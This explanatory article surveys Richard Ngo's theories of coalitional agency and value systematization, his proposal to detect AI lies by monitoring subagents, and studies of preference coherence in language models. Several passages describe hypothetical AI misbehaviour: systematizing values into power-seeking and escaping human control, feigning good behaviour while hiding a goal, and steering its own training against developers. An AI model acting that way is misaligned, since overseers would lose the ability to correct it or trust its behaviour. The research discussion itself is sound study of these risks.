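# Richard Ngo's turn to coalitional and scale-free theories of intelligent agency

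## What did Richard Ngo change his mind about, and how does the new work differ from testing AI models?

Coalitional agency is the AI researcher Richard Ngo's proposal that every agent, meaning anything that forms beliefs and acts on goals, consists of smaller agents that compete and cooperate. Each of these consists of smaller agents in turn. Ngo hopes to turn the proposal into a mathematical theory that is scale-free, meaning that it holds for the parts of a mind, a whole person, a company or a country. Marvin Minsky built *Society of Mind* on the same underlying idea in 1986, as Ngo acknowledges. Ngo sketched his attempt at a formal version in March 2025 on LessWrong, an online forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place.

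Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to have the goals and behaviour that people intend. Agent foundations is research that seeks mathematical principles of reasoning, choice and goals in any agent, including agents nobody has built. Its usual model is the expected utility maximizer, which assigns each outcome a probability and a numerical score, then picks the action with the highest average score. It would choose a coin toss that yields 10 or nothing over a sure score of 4, because the toss averages 5. A subagent is a part of an agent with its own beliefs and goals, which are roughly consistent with each other. A subagent may be as large as a whole ideology, but the more consistency one demands, the smaller it gets, and under a strict standard it may cover only the beliefs and desires about a single object.

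### Career and departure from OpenAI

In 2018, Ngo joined a small team at the AI company DeepMind that worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can generalize as widely as humans do. In 2019 he helped train virtual characters to follow written instructions. He recalls being very unproductive at it in *What just happened?*, part of a 2026 retrospective series.

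He became better known for explaining the problem. In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), Ngo distinguished the objective designers give a system from the goals the system develops. He also argued that expected utility maximization was too thin an account of goal-directed behaviour, and proposed six abilities instead: self-awareness, planning, consequentialism, scale, coherence and flexibility. In a 2022 interview, AXRP's *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, he compared intelligence to size. Height, width and weight are different measures, but it still makes sense to call one machine bigger than another. He compiled and maintained the *AGI Safety Fundamentals alignment curriculum*, the reading list for an introductory course. In late 2021 he debated the difficulty of alignment at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the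 organisation most closely associated with agent foundations. MIRI published the transcripts.

By then Ngo had moved to OpenAI, where he worked on governance. He announced his resignation on Wednesday 13 November 2024, three weeks after his manager, Miles Brundage, had left (Meyer 2024, *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert*). "There was no single main driver of my decision," Ngo told colleagues in a message quoted in Data Center Dynamics' *Richard Ngo quits OpenAI governance team*. He had unanswered questions about the previous twelve months, which began with the board's dismissal of the chief executive, Sam Altman, and Altman's quick return. These questions made it harder for him to trust that work at OpenAI would benefit the world in the long term. He also wrote that the "making AGI" half of the company's mission seemed on track, but that he had gradually realized how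 hard it was to contribute to the half about making it go well. He had enjoyed his time at OpenAI and planned to do mostly independent research on governance and alignment, according to Transformer's *Yet another AI safety researcher has left OpenAI*.

These reasons concern trust, not a new theory of agency. The retrospective gives one example. Altman had argued that faster progress on algorithms would be safer because it would leave less unused hardware for a later breakthrough to exploit all at once. Ngo accepted this until he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add to the stock of hardware that was supposed to be the danger.

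### The change of mind about agent foundations

In the comments under the March 2025 post, a reader remembered Ngo saying that he had put agent foundations in the course as a compromise, without thinking it a useful direction, and asked what had changed. Ngo replied that he had simply changed his mind. The subject was optional in the course; a participant's notes, Reynolds's *AI Safety Summary (Q1 2023 Cohort)*, list it as an alternative to governance in week seven.

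Ngo used to object that agent foundations seemed to concern agents with unlimited computing power, which he did not find relevant to real systems. He now values the field as the study of idealized interaction among many agents. He gives the example of logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. It runs a market in which many simple programs trade bets on the statements. The full method needs an impractical amount of computation, which is what Ngo had noticed earlier. But it also shows how a crowd of limited traders can jointly behave like one good reasoner, which is close to what a theory of coalitions needs.

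Ngo had already found expected utility maximization inadequate in 2020. By 2025, he had changed his mind about whether abstract theory could do better. He says this came partly from seeing his own concepts break and re-form, which made him more hopeful about conceptual progress in general. That explains his change of mind but gives an outsider little reason to share it. His specific objections to the standard model might give more reason. The model separates beliefs from goals, but real agents express both in the same concepts, so changing the concepts changes both. It also fits poorly with agents that learn habits by trial and error long before they know why the habits work.

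### How this differs from testing models

Most alignment work today is empirical. Researchers train, test or inspect existing models to find out whether they do what people intend. In *What just happened?*, for example, Ngo discusses OpenAI's test of InstructGPT, a language model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's labellers preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to those of a 175-billion-parameter model that had only learned from examples. The test showed that the training worked on answers the labellers could judge, but it could not show how a model would behave on tasks too hard for people to check.

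A comparison like this describes particular models under one set of conditions. Ngo argues for theory because alignment needs some assurance about systems far more capable than any that researchers can test now. Engineering results may or may not carry over to those systems. Scientific theories have sometimes generalized extremely far, and Ngo thinks that without their example, the whole hope of predictably shaping such a large transition would be very speculative. He contrasts his view with that of a senior alignment researcher at Anthropic, who told him that the best way to track progress was to use Claude and see how aligned it was.

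Ngo objects to research that aims at a better-behaved product rather than at facts that generalize, but not to experiments as such. He praises the AI company Anthropic's early work on mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computations inside a network, and he thinks parts of that field could lead to a scientific revolution. Still, unlike empirical work, coalitional agency has no measured results.

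A commenter on the retrospective argued that intelligence is probably too complicated for physics-like theories, so any such theory will rest on absurd simplifications, and that studying human intelligence more closely looked more relevant. Ngo answered that physics looked hopelessly complicated before Newton, as did life before Darwin, and that people working on a subject can't easily tell whether it is messy or just not yet understood. He granted that some fields have stayed messy, and did not say how likely this one is to succeed. An early contributor to agent foundations also had doubts. MIRI's researchers had cited this person's work for a main result about how programs can cooperate by proving things about each other. The contributor called the field extremely fun but saw little connection between it and the AI systems that companies are building now.

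### From theory to lie detection

Because people kept asking, Ngo posted a four-step plan on LessWrong for how the theory might eventually be of practical use.

The first step is to develop the theory itself, a mathematical account of intelligent agents in terms of the interactions between their subagents. Ngo says it should make new predictions about AI behaviour and explain the "Waluigi effect", the apparent tendency of a chatbot trained to play a well-behaved character to switch to the opposite one. It should also solve the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent that can reason about its own program must choose between a five-dollar and a ten-dollar note. If the agent in fact takes the five, then in ordinary logic every statement that begins "if I take the ten" is true, including "if I take the ten, I get nothing". An agent that proves this statement about itself will take the five. Ngo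 suggests assigning a separate subagent to work out the value of each choice. Whether the whole agent chooses well then depends on how the two subagents reason about each other. He does not yet say what the right relationship between them is, but he hopes the theory will answer questions of that sort.

In step two, researchers would look for subagents inside real neural networks. They would search for the patterns of interaction that the theory predicts, both in the weights (the numbers set by training) and in the activations (the numbers the network computes for each input). Ngo models this step on a 2022 study by Collin Burns and colleagues, who looked for beliefs in a similar way. In probability theory, the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to one, so they searched a language model's activations for something that follows this rule.

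The third step is to draw "maps" of what motivates the most advanced systems by working out which behaviours go with which subagent. The maps should improve with effort. Ngo imagines that the most active high-level subagents might predict 80% of the variance in an AI's choices, and that their own subagents might predict 80% of the remainder. Two levels would then cover 96%, and a third at the same rate would bring the total above 99%. Nobody has measured these figures, which only illustrate the kind of explanation he wants.

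In the last step, once the map exists, one could monitor which subagents are active while the system runs and use the patterns to detect lies and anomalies. Unlike tests such as OpenAI's, this monitoring would not depend on people being able to judge the model's answers.

Ngo concedes that the monitor would miss some failures, because low-level subagents might activate in combinations that produce behaviour nobody would expect from the high-level ones. He notes that the Alignment Research Center, a theoretical research group, seems to aim at such worst cases. He thinks that even an AI much more intelligent than humans would find it hard to contort its thinking this way on purpose, and that it makes sense to solve the average case before the worst one. His claim about such an AI is a conjecture, since none exists yet, and much of the plan's value against a deceptive system depends on it.

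When Ngo posted the plan, he was on step one, mostly trying to extend existing mathematics. He wrote that he would pursue the theory even if he thought the later steps would fail, because he trusts the general rule that fundamental knowledge is worth having. He also wrote that reasoning backwards from an ambitious goal to a scientific advance feels "pretty silly". So the four steps are better read as an example of how the theory could help than as the reason for the work.

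One commenter was pessimistic about step one and even more so about the later steps. They expected current networks to be "kludgy messes" with no neat subagents to find, however good the theory. Another replied that if systems do converge on this hierarchical structure as they become more powerful agents, some trace of it should already be distinguishable from noise in today's language models. On that view, the theory would fit AI systems better as they advance, and methods that start from individual network components would fit them worse. The two disagreed about whether the convergence happens at all, and neither had evidence that settled it.

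### Doubts about "alignment research" as a category

Ngo's distance from mainstream alignment work also comes from his objection to a common distinction. Researchers commonly separate alignment research, which is supposed to make AI safer, from capabilities research, which makes it more powerful, and they hope to speed up the first relative to the second. In August 2024, three months before he resigned, Ngo argued in *Defining alignment research* (2024) that this distinction was confused, because alignment and capabilities are primarily properties of AI systems, and it is much less clear what it means to sort research projects by them. A reader's review agreed that much research inevitably serves both ends, but maintained that projects still differ in degree. Some approaches are often enough to advance capabilities but unlikely to be enough to solve alignment, which the review considered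 a reason to prefer others.

By 2026 Ngo held his position more firmly. *What just happened?* is largely a history of how safety-minded researchers advanced the frontier. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind InstructGPT. Alignment researchers adopted it as a first step towards supervising systems that humans cannot easily check. It also made models much more pleasant to use, as the labellers' preference for the much smaller model suggests. Ngo concludes that the technique mattered a great deal to ChatGPT and to the investment that followed. Paul Christiano, one of its pioneers, has argued that ordinary training on good dialogues would have had a very similar effect. OpenAI's comparison supports Ngo on what users like, but it doesn't show how the market would have received a slightly worse chatbot.

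Ngo blames motivated reasoning and an unwillingness to criticize powerful people. One commenter offered a simpler explanation, that capabilities were much easier to advance than alignment and drawing attention to AGI was bound to make some people race towards it. If so, it isn't obvious that there was a better route. Ngo nevertheless gives up "alignment research" as a rallying cry, though he still considers the alignment problem real and extremely important.

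Ngo wants a new scientific paradigm instead. In *The ML ontology and the alignment ontology* (February 2026), he had contrasted two ontologies, or sets of basic concepts that a field thinks with. In the retrospective, he argues more generally that science advances when new concepts link up into an ontology that replaces the old one. According to another writer's response, *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, the biggest mistake Ngo finds in the field is the failure to recognize this. Ngo considers agent foundations the only part of alignment that consistently aims at such progress, and therefore the only part that is reliably good to promote. He thinks funders badly underfunded it. In 2017, the foundation Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million and OpenAI $30 million.

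As Ngo reads the earlier debate, both MIRI and Christiano saw understanding intelligence mainly as a way to build a safe AGI from scratch. Ngo instead wants to use that understanding to align the neural networks that companies will build anyway, without having it themselves.

Ngo argues that new concepts are powerful, so a commenter asked why a successful theory of agency would not speed up capabilities as well. Ngo called this a deep gap that he would need to bridge. He has intuitions that agent foundations helps alignment much more than capabilities, but he had not yet turned them into an argument. Without one, his preferred research is open to the same objection he raises against other people's research.

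### Since 2025

Ngo ended the March 2025 post by asking for collaborators, especially mathematically strong ones. He invited junior researchers to work with him through MATS, a mentoring programme in AI safety, and announced a series of workshops for experienced researchers. He has since drafted a curriculum, *Understanding Intelligent Agency*.

Slow theoretical work makes most sense if there is time for it, and Ngo thinks there is. In 2026 he predicted that superintelligence would not arrive within eight years, but that change would be fast enough to make people feel that those who expected it soon had been right. One respondent disagreed "pretty strongly", arguing that many advocates of short timelines had put even odds on dates still in the future, and that forecasters should lose much credit only once a date they gave 80% or 90% has passed. Ngo answered that he was not ranking forecasters.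 He said models had improved much faster than expected on tasks with checkable answers, and much more unevenly than leading safety researchers had foreseen, which suggested to him that people were confused about what they were forecasting. The respondent then said they might partly agree if the exceptions to superintelligence turned out to be minor.

Also in 2026, by Ngo's account, the research organisation Resolution offered him a job in agent foundations but withdrew it after he had signed, because it worried that his public political statements would make it harder to hire other researchers. Ngo replied that if the principles of agency are scale-free, evidence from politics, economics and sociology can improve technical alignment work, so an organisation that discourages such thinking will do that work less well. Commenters who defended the decision said that a controversial early hire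 could put off colleagues, particularly newcomers to the field who did not know Ngo's earlier work, and that an employer might reasonably consider a person's views when the job requires philosophical and moral judgement.

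## How could an AI's values become simpler, and what might resist the change?

Before Ngo described agents as coalitions, he worked on the narrower question of what happens to an AI's values as it gets smarter. In the 2023 post *Value systematization*, he argued that they may get simpler. Value systematization is the process in which an agent comes to see its earlier values as special cases of simpler and broader ones. Ngo considers it the most plausible way for an AGI to end up with large-scale goals that give it a reason to take over.

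### From many values to a few

Ngo models the process on how scientific beliefs become simpler. General relativity includes Newton's mechanics as a special case, and evolutionary theory explained many separate facts about animals as examples of traits that help them reproduce. The closest parallel he could find in neural networks was grokking, where a network that seems to have finished learning can become much better at handling new examples if it is trained further.

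Scientists trade off a theory's simplicity against its fit with the data. Ngo describes a similar tradeoff for values, between simplicity and conservatism, meaning an agent's tendency to preserve the values and goals it already has. His main human example is utilitarians, who start from much the same moral intuitions as everyone else but end up caring mainly about maximizing welfare. Someone who used to value honesty for its own sake may decide that it matters only for its effects, and start lying whenever a lie is useful. Utilitarianism gives clear answers where ordinary intuitions conflict, but some are hard to accept, so Ngo thinks it appeals mostly to people who care far more about simplicity than about conservatism. He also warns against generalizing from morality. People rarely feel any urge to systematize their taste in food, and AIs may systematize less than people do.

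Suppose training rewards an AI for curiosity and for getting access to more tools. At first it values both, alongside obedience and honesty, and this does little harm, because anything drastic would conflict with several of its other values. Then it finds that knowledge and tools both let it do more, and comes to value them as cases of gaining power over the world. On familiar tasks it may behave as before, but a desire for power gives it a reason to escape human control that curiosity did not. Systematization can also turn out well. An AI that values human morality and coordination with other AIs might come to value benevolence towards all agents. Ngo worries that the change is hard to predict or detect. It may also come late, as when a politician promises to govern well but thinks seriously about what to do with power only after winning.

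Ordinary training creates some of the pressure towards simpler values and some of the resistance to them. Gradient descent adjusts a network's weights in small steps, which favours existing values. It also tends to find simple solutions, and developers deliberately strengthen that tendency. A capable model might also work out which new values would best unify its old ones, and training could then encode that conclusion in its weights.

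Values can also become narrower, which Ngo calls value concretization. An AI might learn to value acquiring resources and then go through further training in which money is the only resource available. Valuing money would earn just as much reward, and if that value is simpler, the broader one may disappear. Concretization can also work together with systematization. If an AI systematizes nine of its ten values into one, the tenth becomes disproportionately complex, and dropping it simplifies the whole set considerably. This would be harmful if the tenth value were honesty. But Ngo thought concretization might also work against deception. If an AI behaves well only so that it can pursue some other goal later, and that goal hardly ever affects what it does, valuing good behaviour directly might be simpler.

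### Why would a mind do this at all?

One commenter argued that an agent that values X, Y and Z for their own sake gains nothing by rewriting itself to value W, even if W summarizes all three. It might use W as a shortcut in planning, but it would keep checking the results against X, Y and Z. On this view, humans drift towards valuing the shortcut itself only because they forget which values they started with.

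Ngo replied that the original values are usually too vague to keep as they are. For example, two moral rules give no answer when they conflict. Similarly, people before Darwin believed that organisms were well fitted to their surroundings, but this idea was mixed with theology, and Darwin's theory changed it as well as explaining it. The commenter then gave a clearer example: someone who wants a particular gear to turn once a minute has no reason to change this goal after learning what the whole machine does. Ngo answered that this person might come to care about whichever gear drives the piston, which could be easier to define than the original gear if that gear's material is gradually replaced. The commenter saw this as the person discovering what they had valued all along.

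By the end of the exchange, Ngo claimed only that agents systematize insofar as they value simplicity, or insofar as their concepts are incomplete and they want well-defined preferences across many situations. Another reader asked why anyone should want that, since people regularly go with whichever value feels stronger at the moment. Ngo's best reason, which he gave in 2024, was that an agent that pursues its goals hard will keep running into edge cases, and if it decides each one arbitrarily, its concepts will become much more complex. This makes some systematization likely in ambitious agents, but it doesn't establish how much.

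The AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit doubted that the human examples show what Ngo thinks they do. Kulveit started from active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which goals are predictions so firm that the agent acts to make them true. In this account, a fixed expectation about body temperature produces a general goal of staying warm and narrower goals about clothing. Each level keeps adjusting to the levels above and below, so no special process of systematization is needed. Many people who call themselves hardcore utilitarians seemed to Kulveit to have a somewhat confused verbal part that fights with their other parts and sometimes suppresses them.

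Ngo answered that some people systematize far more than others of similar intelligence, so a process that runs in everyone all the time can't be the whole explanation. He moved closer to Kulveit's picture in a later comment, which describes the mind as two overlapping inverted pyramids. One rests on a few visceral motives, such as fear of death, and the other on a few philosophical ones, such as maximizing utility. The philosophical side tries to systematize the rest of the mind, but either can't observe the mind's deepest motives or opposes them. Ngo wrote that he felt pretty confused about this. If the picture is right, the simple principles a person sincerely states may be a poor guide to what they do.

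### The argument for squiggle maximizers

Taken to an extreme, systematization would produce a squiggle maximizer, a hypothetical AI that wants to fill the universe with a small pattern worthless to humans. In 2024 Ngo set out an argument that increasingly intelligent AIs would converge on goals of this kind. He presented it as a reconstruction of Yudkowsky's thinking, without claiming that he or Yudkowsky would endorse it.

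The argument begins with the premise that as agents get smarter, they compress their representations, describing more of the world in less space. For example, someone who knows a scientific law doesn't need to store every observation it explains.

As the next premise, Ngo suggests that the simplest goals are those whose total value is a sum over many small parts. An agent that counts squiggles can score each region of space separately, whereas an agent that wants a fair society has to compare each person's position with everyone else's. The simplest goals are also broad, because a goal limited to "this room" needs a definition of a room, with all its edge cases, while a goal that covers everything the agent could ever affect does not.

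If the pressure to compress also applies to goals and continues indefinitely, the goals of AIs will converge on making as many copies as possible of some small thing. Ngo compares this to utilitarians who would fill the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure. Penalizing strange behaviour in training might not prevent this, because an AI that understands its situation could behave well for strategic reasons. Its real goal would then hardly affect its behaviour, so pressure towards simplicity could reshape the goal freely. In 2023 Ngo hoped that the same pressure would remove such a hidden goal altogether. Nobody knows whether the goal would be reshaped or removed.

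Ngo found the compression premise too strong. All of chemistry follows in theory from particle physics, but deriving every fact would be impractical for a chemist, so intelligent minds store the facts as well as the theory. He instead made the weaker claim that smarter agents organize their knowledge into a more systematic hierarchy, and admitted that he could support this only with intuitions.

A commenter objected that describing a goal more briefly doesn't make it a different goal. An AI that must pick 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 may learn the concept of an even number and describe its task in fewer words, but it will still pick the same numbers. Ngo replied that this is true only while the old goal makes sense. Someone who wants to reach the edge of the earth and then learns that the earth is round can keep the goal only by imagining a world with different physics. Adopting a new goal, such as going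 into space, is much simpler. This explains why goals change when the concepts behind them stop making sense, but going into space is still a recognizably human ambition, very different from making squiggles.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that his argument doesn't depend on the squiggles being small. They could be giant mechanical clocks, as long as they have no value even on a very generous view of what is valuable. He expects small things because many goals are scored at a point per item, and an AI can make more items if they are smaller. When Ngo asked for a rough number, Yudkowsky put the odds that a misaligned superintelligence would mainly value tiny squiggles at 1:3 against, or one in four. He said he had never considered the question before and could be off by one or two orders of magnitude. He added that it wouldn't shock him if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated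 than human ones. His case for danger therefore doesn't rely on convergence to very simple goals, only on the goals being worthless to humans.

### The coalitional frame

Ngo's main answer to the squiggle argument was that AIs might resist such a change. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had argued that agents with very different goals all have reason to protect them, since an agent whose goals change will stop pursuing the old ones. But an agent can't simply freeze its goals. In *Coalitional agency*, Ngo gives the example of a medieval believer whose highest goal is to get to heaven, but who then learns that heaven doesn't exist. To keep acting on that goal, the believer would have to reason from ever more convoluted hypotheticals in which God exists after all, so it is more sensible to drop the goal or adapt it.

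An agent both preserves and systematizes its goals, and Ngo proposed the coalitional frame to think about the balance. The frame assumes that goals behave like subagents that understand their situation and look after their own interests. It also assumes that the agent has a drive to systematize, which bargains with the other goals over how they all develop. Finally, it assumes that outside incentives don't dominate, though they affect each goal's bargaining position and how easily the goals can make binding agreements. Such agents would depend heavily on their history. A goal that secured its influence early could keep it among much more sophisticated goals, as Ngo says his childhood goals still do in him.

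He raised an objection to each assumption. Researchers still debate whether whole AIs are aware of their situation, so it is more speculative to assume that their parts are. Ngo finds it hard to describe inner conflict in humans without granting the parts some awareness, and he expects similar dynamics in other agents. He calls the assumption plausible for a part as large as a worldview, but less plausible for smaller parts. His argument from human conflict assumes a similarity between humans and other agents that a scale-free theory would have to establish.

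Bargaining also matters only if an AI has some control over how it changes, and gradient descent updates an AI without its consent. Ngo answers that AIs will gain influence over their training in the long term. They could select or write their own training data, choose what to explore or think about during training to steer the updates, or persuade people to train them differently. Early models would lack these abilities, so they couldn't protect their values this way. Most of these abilities would also worry anyone trying to control an AI.

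The hardest part is making the agreements hold. Suppose an early version of an AI secures a promise that a tenth of all future resources will go to one of its projects. A later version thinks the project is a mistake, nobody enforces the promise, and breaking it would free up those resources. In decision theory, agents can sometimes cooperate because each can predict how the other reasons, but here the earlier version is usually not intelligent enough to predict the later one. Ngo suggests an argument from symmetry instead. If I break my past self's commitments, my future self may break mine, so many agents might settle on keeping their word as the obvious policy. But this gives the later version a reason to keep the promise only if its own conduct affects what its successors do. A version that could lock in its plans for good would have no such reason. Ngo does not claim to have solved this,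 and says a key goal of the research is to find out whether such a policy exists.

Two ideas from decision theory encouraged Ngo. One was Scott Garrabrant's rejection of the independence axiom, a standard assumption behind expected utility. The other was updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy it would have chosen before it learned what it now knows. He reads its main prescription as "respect your past selves".

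If the frame is right, an AI may resist becoming a squiggle maximizer as long as its existing goals have enough bargaining power. Squiggle maximizers would then be the limiting case in which the drive to systematize always wins. It would also mean that safety measures could help even if the AI can get around them. A subagent that shares human aims might gain influence over the others because it could easily warn people about them, even if it never does.

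### Competition and the generational contract

Another reader worried that expected utility maximizers might find it easy to combine their goals and form a winning coalition. Humans and human-friendly AIs would then feel pressure to simplify their own goals to join, before they properly understood what they wanted. Ngo at first doubted that agents with explicit goals would be competitive enough for this to matter. But then he considered companies, whose fairly explicit goal of maximizing shareholder value helps them raise money and acquire one another. He accepted that he was trying to get the benefits of simple, readable goals without the usual drawbacks.

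Ngo's reasons for optimism were that the universe is big enough for generous bargains, and that few agents alive at any time want their goals to become much simpler, which gives agents a reason to coordinate against it. He also proposed a "generational contract", under which more powerful agents keep spending some of their resources on the values of their weaker ancestors, so that each generation has less reason to fight the next. One commenter agreed that agents probably won't need to simplify their goals to compete, but wasn't reassured by the size of the universe, because someone who values twice the resources twice as much never has plenty to spare, however much they have.

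The contract later became part of "fractal empowerment", Ngo's sketch of an ideology for a future with AI. More capable agents would help less capable ones, especially their ancestors, gain power and cultivate virtues, such as loyalty and integrity, that make a group hard to divide. Ngo prefers empowerment to welfare as the aim because a conqueror can more easily claim to have improved people's welfare than to have increased their power. Unenhanced humans would be something like the "inner child" in a healthy adult, young and not very clever, but cared for by the rest.

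Ngo based part of this on updateless decision theory, and a commenter objected that the theory supports cooperation only between agents whose choices are closely linked. An ancestor that can't predict how its descendants reason can't make its behaviour depend on theirs. Ngo replied that some correlation remains even between quite different agents. The commenter answered with a prisoner's dilemma in which two players get 5 each if both cooperate and 2 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 10 and the other gets 1. If the other player makes the same choice with probability *p*, cooperating yields 1 + 4*p* on average and defecting yields 10 − 8*p*, so cooperating is better only when *p* is above 75%. A weak correlation between humans and a superintelligence would not be enough. Another reader added that no such contract can replace alignment, because the conflict may begin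 with an AI whose alignment has already failed.

### Do larger models have more coherent preferences?

Measurements from 2025 and 2026 address part of this question. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models which they preferred in pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeated the questions, swapped the order of the options, and then looked for cycles, in which a model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. Random answers would produce a cycle in a quarter of sets of three outcomes. The rate fell as models became more capable, and was below 1% in the largest models.

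Mazeika and colleagues also fitted a utility model that gives each outcome an average score and a variance. The AI should choose the higher-scoring outcome more reliably when the gap between the averages is larger relative to the combined variance. If the averages are 1 apart and each variance is 0.5, it should choose that outcome 84% of the time. A good fit means that a single ranking plus noise describes the AI's answers.

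Their result fits Ngo's expectation that smarter systems have more orderly values, but an orderly ranking need not be simple. A model could rank 500 outcomes without any cycles and still like each for an unrelated reason. The study also compares different models, so it doesn't show one model's old values turning into special cases of new ones. Some of the trend may come from larger models answering more decisively, since a model that is indifferent and picks at random also produces cycles.

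Later work found similarly consistent preferences in narrower settings. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested choices between investment portfolios. Scores for avoiding cycles ran from 0.957 for a small Qwen model to a perfect 1.000 for OpenAI's frontier models. The models did worst on independence of irrelevant alternatives, the rule that adding an option shouldn't change the choice between existing ones. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) covers seven models and four subjects, including countries and policies. A single ranking for each model and subject predicted 94.4% of the choices held out from the fit. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 93.6%, close to the average, so a model doesn't have to be very large to be highly consistent. The paper also found a gap between the preferences that models state and what they do.

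Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) objected in *Incoherent Values?* that it is easy to fit a ranking to a fixed set of answers, and tested whether preferences carry over to new cases. They took statements from *Utility Engineering* and used an AI model to write six variations of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome desirable and three with more. Each statement and its variations formed a seven-step ladder, and 100 ladders remained after checks. They compared every step with 30 other statements, 20 times each. A model that likes an outcome should choose it at least as often when there is more of what makes it good, so the score is the share of ladder comparisons in which the model's rate of choosing the outcome never falls from one step to the next.

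| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict because a model fails if it has just one extra loss in twenty at a single step. Even so, the medium-sized model does better than the largest in both columns, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that coherence simply grows with scale. In several comparisons, time to reason made a larger difference than model size. Ngo suggested that a model might systematize its values by thinking about them. But these models may just have read the options more carefully, and better answers in one session don't show a lasting change in values.

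*LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (Ford, Bahk and colleagues, 2026) reports large, persistent inconsistencies in six models' estimates of, for example, how much a user would pay for a flight or a hotel. These estimates concern someone else's preferences, so they are weak evidence of the models' own.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) is more relevant to coalitions because it found that several rankings predicted models' choices better than one. If a model has one underlying ranking plus random noise, and it picks A over B 80% of the time and B over C 70% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. Every model tested broke this rule on every dataset, more often than any single ranking with noise could explain. This is compatible with the 94.4% above, because a ranking can predict most choices while its remaining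 errors still follow a pattern. A coalition whose members take turns in control could produce such answers, but so could a single system that interprets the question differently from one pair to the next. A ranking fitted to answers is also much less than a subagent, which would need its own beliefs and goals.

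## Can agents with different goals merge into one agent?

The coalitional frame starts from a single agent whose goals bargain with each other. A scale-free theory also has to cover separate agents that join together, such as two AIs that pool their resources. Wei Dai (2008), in *trade or merge?*, compared such AIs with two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to bargain and enforce contracts. Companies that merge avoid some of this, but have more trouble keeping managers loyal to the owners. Dai thought AIs might find merging much more attractive, because they could create a third AI to serve them both. *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost* develops the idea, predicting that AIs could coordinate more easily than humans by combining their utility functions, the numerical scores they give to outcomes. Ngo doubts that this is the right model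 of a merger.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under certain assumptions, a group's utility function must be a weighted sum of its members' utility functions. For a group of *n* members:

*U* = *w*₁*u*₁ + *w*₂*u*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*u*ₙ

Each *u* is one member's utility, and each *w* is the weight the group gives that member. According to *Harsanyi’s simple “proof” of utilitarianism*, the original theorem allows unequal weights.

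The theorem assumes that the group and each of its members are expected utility maximizers, and that they all agree on the probabilities. It also assumes Pareto indifference, meaning that if every member is indifferent between two lotteries (gambles over outcomes), so is the group. If the group also prefers whatever all its members prefer, the weights can't be negative.

Pareto indifference rules out a preference for fairness. Suppose Alice and Bob must share ten cakes, and each one's utility is the number of cakes they get. Alice is indifferent between five cakes for certain and a coin toss for all ten, and so is Bob. The merged agent must therefore be indifferent too, even though the toss leaves either Alice or Bob with nothing. As *Total utilitarianism is fine* explains, the merged agent takes on its members' attitudes to risk as well as their goals.

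The assumption about probabilities matters too. In *Bayesian rationality vs. voluntary mergers* (2008), Dai imagined two AIs that find a locked safe. Each values the contents at 3, and trying a combination costs money that would otherwise be worth 2. Each AI is 90% sure of a different combination, so it expects 2.7 from its own and would try it. A merged AI that averaged their beliefs would give each combination a 45% chance, expect only 1.35 from either, and try neither. Knowing this, the two AIs would refuse to merge.

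### Dividing ten cakes

In Ngo's example, Alice and Bob divide ten cakes. If Alice gets *a* of them, the merged agent's utility is *w*ₐ*a* + *w*ᵦ(10 − *a*), where *w*ₐ and *w*ᵦ are Alice's and Bob's weights. Moving one cake from Bob to Alice changes the total by *w*ₐ − *w*ᵦ, so whoever has even a slightly higher weight gets all ten cakes. If the weights are equal, all divisions score the same, so the agent allocates the cakes arbitrarily and any small bribe could tip it towards one side.

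This all-or-nothing result comes from the linear utilities, not from Harsanyi's formula. Suppose each person's utility is the square root of their number of cakes, so that each extra cake is worth less than the last. With weights of two for Alice and one for Bob, the merged agent maximizes 2√*a* + √(10 − *a*). At the best division, a little more cake would add as much to this sum if it went to Alice as if it went to Bob, so 1/√*a* = 1/(2√(10 − *a*)). Then *a* = 4(10 − *a*), so Alice gets eight cakes and Bob gets two. Ngo's post leaves this case out, but he agreed when a commenter pointed out that diminishing returns lead to a sensible split.

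The same commenter argued that even the linear case is less troubling than it looks, because linear agents would agree to give everything to whoever is cheaper to supply. Suppose the merged agent has a budget of 10, and after the parties make their deal, a fair coin decides which of them gets cakes at a cost of 1 each and which at a cost of 2. If the whole budget goes to the cheaper party, that party gets 10 cakes and the other gets none, so each expects 5 before the coin is tossed. If they split the budget equally, each gets 5 cakes when cheap and 2.5 when expensive, an average of 3.75. A merged agent that weights both parties equally would give the whole budget to the cheaper one without any special instruction.

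Ngo accepted this too and called his original wording "a bit lazy". His real complaint was that such a deal fails once the bargaining is slightly less than ideal. Each party has a reason to lie about how much it costs to supply. In Ngo's example, a party exaggerates how hard it is to supply, which might win it a larger weight in compensation. Once the parties have fixed the weights, the expensive party has the opposite incentive, because it would get five cakes instead of none by pretending to be cheap. A party that learns it will get no cake also has a strong reason to break the deal. Outsiders can exploit the deal too. If a friend of Alice offers the coalition cheap pies on condition that Alice eats them, the coalition may spend Bob's money on food for Alice.

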